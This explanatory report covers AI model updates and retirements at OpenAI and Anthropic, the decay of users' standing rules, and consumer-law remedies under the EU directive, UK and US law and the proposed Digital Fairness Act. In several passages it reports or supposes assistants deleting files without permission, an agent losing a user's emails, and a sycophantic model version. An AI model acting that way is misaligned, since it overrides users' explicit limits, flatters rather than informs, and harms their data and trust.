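On June 6, 2025, about five weeks after making the promises, OpenAI reported that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The update was meant to improve the length of replies. OpenAI had not announced the deployment in its model release notes or its ChatGPT release notes, so users who relied on them learned of the new version only when OpenAI withdrew it. The company now announces some very small changes. In March 2026, for instance, it told users that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

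Automated monitoring prompted this rollback, unlike the one in April, by detecting an increase in content flags. A company could monitor compliance with common standing rules in the same way, but the note does not describe any such check.

OpenAI was slower to disclose a change in early 2026. On January 10 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two of its settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more reasoning. The first entry about these changes in the release notes is dated February 4, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. For 25 days, people using that setting got less reasoning than before, although the setting and the model kept the same names.

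OpenAI has also been inconsistent about disclosing known limitations. It listed them with updates to voice and search in June 2025, but not in its notes on the GPT-5.5 Instant updates of May 28 and June 24, 2026. Those notes describe better replies and, in May, the removal of a writing feature.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In that day's release note, OpenAI described GPT-5 as bringing together the best of its previous models but did not mention the removal. After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, and by August 12 all paying users had it in their model menu by default.

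OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever decided to retire the model.

The notice, when it came on January 29, 2026, was 15 days. People who used GPT-4o in other ways had longer.

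| Use of GPT-4o | Access ended or will end | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ChatGPT chats | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| Custom GPTs on business and education plans | April 3, 2026 | 64 days from the January announcement |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, the chat version in the API | February 16, 2026 | About three months |
| Dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the date for custom GPTs, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gives the date for the chat version. VentureBeat noted that when OpenAI told developers API access would end, it had not announced a schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

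ChatGPT users could not keep the model they knew by moving to the API. The two dated GPT-4o snapshots that OpenAI still lists are from August and November 2024, so they predate ChatGPT's 2025 updates. OpenAI removed the chat version, which did follow those updates, from the API three days after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI justified the retirement by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say whether this was a share of all users or only of the paying users who could select the model. If it meant all users, the share among those who could select it was higher. For scale, 0.1% of the more than 700 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2025 would be over 700,000 people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reports that a #keep4o campaign raised concerns about accessibility.

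OpenAI moved existing conversations and custom GPTs to newer models automatically, along with any old replies that had broken a user's rules.

### How long a version stays available

AI companies make firmer commitments to paying developers than to people who use the chat apps. The table shows the position in late 2026, and its first column gives the date of the policy or latest notes.

| Product | Notice before retirement | Access to a fixed version |
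| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (June 2026) | Models generally stay for 90 days after a successor appears | Paying users can often select the older model during that time |
| OpenAI API (November 2026) | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Dated snapshots until shutdown |
| Claude apps (November 2026) | The release notes state no period | Models can leave the menu months before they leave the API |
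| Claude API (December 2026) | At least 60 days | Named versions until retirement, with an earliest possible date for most active models |
| gpt-oss, open weights (August 2025) | Not needed for a copy the user runs | Permanent |

ChatGPT's 90-day period applies when one named model replaces another, but not when OpenAI changes a model under the same name, as it did twice with GPT-5.5 Instant within a month. The notes for those updates don't mention a way to stay on the previous version. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May 2026, only paying users could keep the old model for another three months.

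On Enterprise and Edu plans, an administrator can turn on some older ChatGPT models for a limited time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among them, but also states that neither is available in ChatGPT any longer. An administrator would have to check the menu to see whether they are still offered.

OpenAI publishes a shutdown date for each API model it retires and emails the developers who use it. It gave developers using GPT-5 the full six months' notice, but gave those using the dated GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots three. OpenAI's policy allows the shorter period for specialised models, which these snapshots don't resemble. The policy also lets the company move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not cite either or give any other explanation.

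Anthropic now promises less notice before it retires a model. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for publicly released models, except the little-used Claude 1 family, which got 60 days. The current version, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days for all publicly released models. Developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days' notice before its retirement on November 30, 2026. Anthropic still gives new models a minimum lifetime, which is one year from launch for the Claude 5.5 models, so developers can plan further ahead than the notice period alone would allow.

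Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from the model menu in the Claude apps on January 16, 2026, but developers could use Opus 4 until June and Opus 4.1 until August. Access can also end without warning. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on June 12, three days after launching it, and restored it on July 1.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces users who value it to switch and deprives researchers of a model they need for comparisons. The company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point. Until then, preserving the weights doesn't help a user whose rule worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

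Only open weights let a user keep a model version permanently. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 for people to run on their own computers or through a hosting company. A user who keeps the weights, surrounding software and settings unchanged avoids unannounced updates, but a hosting company might change any of these. Even an unchanged model can stop following a rule during a long chat or after compaction. In the CONPACT tests, gpt-oss-120b dropped most standing rules from its summaries.

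Access to a fixed version is also of little use if developers can't test it properly, and some testing tools are disappearing. GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities and accepts no custom temperature, which rules out the two cheapest methods described earlier for detecting a changed model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform to close on November 30, 2026, and referred developers to Promptfoo.

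Companies can also retire the features where users store their rules. In September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs and let users move their instructions into plugins. It advised them to test the migrated versions but had not set a single retirement date.

### OpenAI's page on model changes

*What to expect when models change* is OpenAI's general guidance for ChatGPT users. In the June 2026 version, OpenAI acknowledges that even subtle changes in how a model responds "may affect workflows". This matters to anyone with standing rules, but the page offers them little practical help.

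It provides no notice period and no way to keep or return to an earlier version. It also omits the advice OpenAI gives developers to test important instructions after a change. A user with a rule about deleting files would need that advice at least as much as a developer.

OpenAI instead lets earlier conversations carry over to the new model, along with the interests, preferences and goals that the user has shared. This helps a rule's text reach the new model, but it can't ensure that the new model follows the rule as the old one did.

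OpenAI also directs users to its personality and customisation features, which it says support personalised interactions "even as underlying models evolve". But those features include custom instructions, and adding another may not help if an update has made the model worse at following them.

Much of the rest of the page is about users' feelings. OpenAI recognises that losing a familiar model can be frustrating or disappointing and mentions crisis support for those who need it, which makes sense after the reaction to GPT-4o's removal. But OpenAI treats a model change mainly as the loss of a familiar style, and a user whose assistant has stopped asking before it deletes files has a different problem.

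### What system cards could add

A system card is a report that a company publishes alongside a major model. In its account of the April 2025 failure, OpenAI said it uses system cards to report safety testing for big launches. An incremental update like the one in April may therefore have no system card, even if it changes how the model treats users' rules.

When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it used the internal tests from the model's system card to compare the new personality with the previous one, and reported that sycophancy had not increased. The release note gave no figures, but users learned what OpenAI had compared and whether sycophancy had risen.

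The same comparison for standing rules would need compliance rates for the old and new versions, early and late in a conversation, broken down by kind of rule. OpenAI said in 2025 that it already had extensive evaluations of instruction hierarchy, which test whether a model obeys the right instruction when two conflict. Scores on such tests can't replace these compliance rates. In the goal-drift experiments by Menon and colleagues, a similar measure poorly predicted whether models would keep to their instructions over time.

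### What users can learn about each route of decay

Users can learn least about cases where an assistant stops following a rule that is still in the conversation. OpenAI claimed progress in handling instructions or context over several turns in its notes on search in June 2025 and on GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026. Neither note indicates whether a rule is likely to hold for ten turns or fifty.

Companies document compaction better, though mainly as a convenience. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude would summarise earlier messages when a chat approached its limit, allowing conversations of almost unlimited length. In October 2026, OpenAI told developers that compaction now runs in the background by default in its Agents API. Both notes explain that a summary can replace a user's early messages, but neither includes a warning that the summary may omit the user's rules. Users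 who have told an agent what not to touch are the most likely to need that warning.

Model changes are the easiest to trace. Someone who has recorded when a rule began to fail can often find a model launch or retirement around the same date, which is a reason to rerun their tests. A matching date doesn't prove that the update caused the failure. An update may also be the cause when no announcement matches, because companies can disclose changes late, as happened with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

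ChatGPT's release notes can also explain some failures that aren't decay. For example, since August 2026, temporary chats have ignored custom instructions unless the user chooses a personalised one at the start. Since May 2026, users have been able to click a Sources icon below a reply to see which custom instructions, memories and past chats helped personalise it. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, so the model may have received a rule that isn't listed.

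## What users are owed when an update changes how their rules are followed

AI companies decide what to put in their release notes, but *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) limits how they may change a service that consumers have already signed up for. EU member states have had to apply the directive since January 2022. It doesn't mention AI or standing rules, so a user whose rule stops working has to rely on its general terms.

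### The European rule on changing a digital service

Article 19 of the directive applies when a company supplies a digital service over a period of time and changes it more than it needs to in order to keep meeting the contract. It sets four conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The company informs the consumer of the change clearly.
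4. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company also gives reasonable advance notice, in a form the consumer can keep. The notice describes the change, its timing and the right to leave.

A consumer who suffers more than minor harm can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. The company can avoid this by letting the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost, if it still meets the contract.

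In a hypothetical example, Marta, who lives in Spain, pays €240 on January 1 to use an AI assistant for a year. In her saved instructions, she tells it never to use lists and to ask before deleting a file. On July 1 the company replaces the model, and the assistant starts breaking both rules.

The directive protects Marta only if she is a consumer, that is, if she uses the assistant outside her trade or profession. It would not normally protect a business that builds on the API, even though AI companies promise those customers the longest notice. It can protect people who pay nothing if the company uses their personal data for more than supplying the service and meeting legal duties. Training models on their chats would probably count as such a use.

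Replacing the model is clearly a change to the service. If the assistant had instead stopped following a rule because the chat grew long or a summary left it out, the company might not have changed anything, in which case Article 19 would not apply. Marta would then have to argue that the service had failed to meet the contract in the first place.

The contract must also give a valid reason for the change. The directive's preamble lists adapting to a new technical environment, adapting to a growing number of users, and "other important operational reasons" as examples. Fixing a safety problem would probably qualify. A clause in the terms of service that allowed changes "at any time, for any reason" probably would not, because it gives no reason for them.

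A release note announcing a better model might meet the third condition but not the fourth, which requires advance notice on a "durable medium". The directive defines this as one that stores information addressed personally to the consumer and reproduces it unchanged. An email qualifies, but a public web page that the company can edit does not. If the company never sends Marta a notice, her 30 days have arguably not started, since they run from the later of the two dates.

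Marta would not get much money back. If she leaves on September 1, the company has to refund €80 for the four months she has paid for but won't use. If she can also show that the service failed to meet the contract in July and August, she gets another €40. If she stays and asks for a lower price, and the fault makes the service worth 10% less, she saves €2 a month. Someone on a monthly plan could usually cancel anyway, so advance notice would help them more than the right to leave.

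### Where Marta's claim is weak

Marta first has to show that the company owed her an assistant that follows her rules. A service must suit a particular purpose if the consumer made that purpose known before the contract began and the company accepted it. Marta wrote her rules after she subscribed, and a model's reply of "Understood" probably does not commit the company.

Marta has a better argument under Article 8, which requires a service to have the qualities that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect, given the company's public statements. She could rely on a statement that a new model follows custom instructions better, unless the company shows that the statement didn't influence her decision to subscribe, for example because it came later. OpenAI's help page would count against her because it says only that ChatGPT will "consider" custom instructions.

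It is also hard to establish how often assistants normally follow rules. Most assistants in the tests described earlier sometimes broke them, and companies don't publish compliance rates that a court could use as a benchmark.

A company whose service falls below the normal standard in some respect avoids liability only if it told the consumer specifically about that shortcoming and the consumer separately accepted it when the contract began. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes would not be enough. Nor would a clause supplying the assistant "as is", because Article 22 prevents companies from using the contract to remove these rights.

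The harm must also be more than minor. Under the preamble, this should be judged objectively, by the nature of the service and the features normal for its type. The return of bulleted lists would probably be minor, however much they annoy Marta, while deleting files without asking probably would not. When a consumer wants to end the contract because the service is defective, the company must prove that the defect is minor. Article 19 doesn't specify who must prove how much harm a change has done, so Marta might be better off claiming that the service is defective.

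The last difficulty is proof. Marta has to provide evidence of the defect, but she doesn't have to prove when it began. If the defect appears during the contract, the company must prove that the service met the contract at the relevant time. The preamble justifies this on the grounds that the company knows more and has better access to technical information.

That helps only if Marta can show the defect. Suppose her notes show that 9 of 10 test replies obeyed the rule before the update and 5 of 10 did after it. If the two versions were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would occur about 14% of the time. She can't collect more results from the old model once the company has withdrawn it.

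### Britain and the United States

In Britain, section 40 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* covers contracts that let a company modify digital content. The modified version must still meet the Act's standards of quality, fitness for purpose and description. The company can add or improve features as long as the content still matches its description. Section 40 has no equivalent of Article 19's advance notice or 30-day right to leave.

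A British user who doesn't pay is also in a weaker position than a European one. According to *UK Consumer Rights Act*, an overview by the law firm CMS, the digital content rules require the consumer to have paid something of value, although free content can qualify if it usually comes with goods that people pay for. Consumers can also claim damages under the common law. A court might instead treat a chat assistant as a service, which would require the company to use reasonable care and skill. A company that tested common standing rules before an update could more easily show that it had used such care.

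US federal law has no direct equivalent of Article 19. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

A company that advertised an assistant as always asking before it deletes files would risk a deception case if it knew that an update had made this untrue. A claim that the assistant is "better at following instructions" is harder to challenge, because it can be true on average even if the assistant follows one person's rule less reliably. The unfairness test requires substantial injury, so it fits lost files better than unwanted lists, which rarely cause such injury. Only the Federal Trade Commission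 can enforce section 5, so users who want to sue must rely on state law.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed to replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the final act enters into force. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

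Article 26 of the proposal comes close to giving one kind of standing rule legal force. It covers software that can make contracts for a consumer, such as a shopping agent. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, the consumer would have to choose at first use whether to confirm every contract, none, or only some, such as those above a set price. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the provider would confirm the choice on a durable medium and the consumer could change it at any time.

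If an update made the agent ignore that choice, the provider would presumably be in breach without the user having to show that it had promised the agent would obey. The law would override the user's choice in one situation, when the provider has a conflict of interest, such as earning a commission on the purchase. The agent would then have to disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation, even if the user had told it to buy without asking.

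The article would not help Marta with her files, because deleting a folder doesn't form a contract. Another part of the proposal might help her, because it would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This confirms how lawyers had come to read the existing rules. A company could therefore face a claim for a misleading omission if it knew an update had weakened rule-following and kept quiet so that subscribers would stay.

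### The case for stronger duties

Companies encourage users to rely on standing rules by providing a settings page for them and releasing models that agree to follow them. Most people learn what a product does by using it, not by reading its help pages, which may promise very little. Companies also advertise improvements in rule-following when they launch a model, so it seems fair to expect them to report declines as well.

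The company is also the only party that knows when an update is coming and can test both versions beforehand. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposed act mostly requires companies to provide an off switch for addictive features. She argues that this leaves people to protect themselves from things that companies design, test and profit from. Asking users to retest their rules after every update similarly leaves the work to the people least able to do it.

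The comparison is limited because companies build addictive features on purpose but rarely gain anything from an assistant that forgets a rule. Her argument therefore provides more support for a duty to test updates and inform users than for a penalty for every broken rule.

Companies can also reply that they know an update is coming but can't predict its effects, since researchers have found no reliable signal of which cases will get worse. They therefore shouldn't be held to perfect predictions, but they should still run the tests, which don't require any prediction.

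Some rules protect people or property. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 CERRE paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, finds that existing law gives little guidance on who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or authorises a payment it shouldn't have. Busch argues that without clear liability, consumers have little reason to trust agents with decisions and providers have little incentive to offer such services. The same reasoning applies to an agent with access to someone's files. Busch also thinks regulating agents too late is now a greater risk than regulating them too early.

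### The case against them

Models sometimes have to change for safety reasons, and OpenAI describes model transitions as part of its work on safety, quality and performance. A fixed notice period for all updates could delay urgent fixes. If the law had required a month's notice before every change, OpenAI could not have withdrawn its flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025. An exception for urgent fixes, with an explanation soon afterwards, would solve this problem. OpenAI's API policy already contains such an exception.

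Old versions also cost money to run, because they take up servers and engineers' time even if few people use them. OpenAI says it retires models to focus its efforts on the best experience for everyone. Companies can't keep every version indefinitely, but they can offer a transition period, as they already do for many customers.

A company also can't test every private rule. It can't know in advance that Marta wants her recipes without lists, so it couldn't meet a duty to preserve the effect of every instruction. When the Commission was preparing its proposal, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) similarly objected that a general duty of "fairness by design" would create vague standards. A duty to run a defined set of tests avoids both problems. SEQUOR shows that researchers can build such a set from what users ask for.

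Perhaps the best argument against strong duties is that most updates help users. The official notes to Britain's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* defend section 40 on the grounds that changes to digital content benefit consumers in most cases, and that requiring their consent for each one would create problems for business. Someone who refused every update would also miss improvements in how the assistant follows their other rules.

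An update can be better on average and still be worse in particular cases, as Xu and Wu found when they compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. A user whose rule is now followed less well gains little from the average improvement. This justifies telling users what got worse, but not letting each of them block the update.

Industry groups also argue that Europe already has enough law. DIGITALEUROPE made this argument about manipulative design and automation in 2025. Peters (2026) made a similar complaint for another trade association, CCIA, in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, published the same day as the Commission's proposal. Neither was discussing standing rules, but they are partly right about them. Article 19 already gives consumers notice and a way out when a change does more than minor harm. However, Marta has no evidence that the update caused her problem, and the most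 useful new duties would provide it.

### Six possible duties

Emailing users before an update takes little effort, and anyone can check whether the email arrived. It lets users test their rules on the old model while it is still available. But OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant twice within a month, and people who get an email about every adjustment will stop reading them. Companies should send these emails only when they replace a model or when they find in their own tests that an update made the model less reliable at following some kind of rule. In the second case, the email should name the kind of rule.

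**Published compliance figures** would show how often each version follows common kinds of rule, early and late in a conversation. They would help people choose an assistant and give courts an idea of what level of compliance is normal.

The tests would be cheap, at about $2,200 per version, not counting the judge or staff time. This estimate uses SEQUOR's design of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, or 70,000 replies. If each turn adds 50 tokens from the user and 500 from the assistant, the model processes about 950 million input tokens and generates 35 million output tokens, at assumed prices of $2 and $10 per million, respectively.

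Companies may still be reluctant to publish a figure, because customers can hold them to it. They could also train their models on the published test rules. An independent tester could use a set of secret rules to check the figures, provided the company gave it access to the same product that customers use.

A regression test that runs common user rules on the old and new versions before launch could catch a problem such as GPT-5.6 Sol's decline in exact formatting. Deciding what should count as a failure is difficult, because a company that had to block every update that made any rule less reliable would hardly ever release one. It makes more sense to require companies to report declines in ordinary rules and to block an update only for serious ones. Outsiders can't see whether a company ran the test, so it would have to publish the results or show them to an auditor.

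**Users should be able to keep the old version for a period** so they have time to compare the two versions and reword their rules. They can easily check whether the company provides this. Article 19 already gives companies an incentive to do so, since consumers who can keep the unmodified service at no extra cost lose the right to end the contract. The article doesn't specify how long they must be able to keep it. Ninety days probably only postpones the change, so the right to end the contract should return when the old version is withdrawn. A company should not have to keep a version available if it withdrew that version as unsafe.

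The software can notify the user when a summary leaves out a rule. Wang and colleagues' extractor quickly found nearly all the rules in long histories, which suggests that this is practical. Outside testers could check it by stating a rule, filling the context window and seeing whether the notice appears. The notice would not cover a rule that reaches the model but has no effect.

Users are owed a remedy for harm. Refunding part of the subscription doesn't make up for losing ten years of photographs. The directive's preamble states that consumers should be able to claim compensation that puts them, as far as possible, where they would have been without the defect, but national law sets the details.

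Proving that an update caused the loss can be difficult when the old version also broke the rule now and then. If the share of deletions made without permission rises from 1% to 5%, about four-fifths of the breaches on the new version would not have happened on the old one. If the share rises only from 4% to 5%, about one-fifth would not have happened. Where a court asks whether the update more likely than not caused the loss, the breach rate would have to more than double for the answer to be yes. Users can't measure these rates themselves, so this remedy depends on the company publishing them.

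### A style preference and a deletion rule

The same six duties should demand much more when a rule protects something the user can't replace.

| Duty | "Never use lists" | "Ask before deleting" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance notice | A release note at launch | A personal message beforehand, or straight after an urgent fix |
| Published figures | An average for formatting rules | A separate figure, with the number of trials |
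| Regression test | Report any decline | Hold the update if unapproved deletions increase |
| Old version | A fixed transition period | Available until the user has tested the new one, unless it is less safe |
| Notice of a dropped rule | An entry the user can look up | Stop work and ask |
| Remedy | A chance to cancel | Restore the files, or pay for proven losses |

An assistant that does well in tests of the deletion rule can still break it many times. If it handled a million deletions a day and asked first 99% of the time, it would make 10,000 a day without permission.

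Companies therefore owe users with such rules safeguards that don't depend on the model and so would keep working after it changes. They should offer a confirmation setting that the deletion tool itself enforces, and keep deleted files recoverable for a time. The proposed Article 26 already takes this approach to contracts, and legislators could extend it to other actions that are hard to undo. The drawback would be some extra clicks for people who turn the setting on.

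It is less clear who would owe this duty when the agent and the model come from different suppliers. OpenClaw, the agent in the inbox incident, is open source, and the 2019 directive generally excludes open-source software if consumers neither pay for it nor provide personal data for other uses. Someone who lost emails to the agent might therefore have no claim against its makers under the directive. To claim against the model's supplier, they would have to show that the model was at fault rather than the agent's handling of the conversation.
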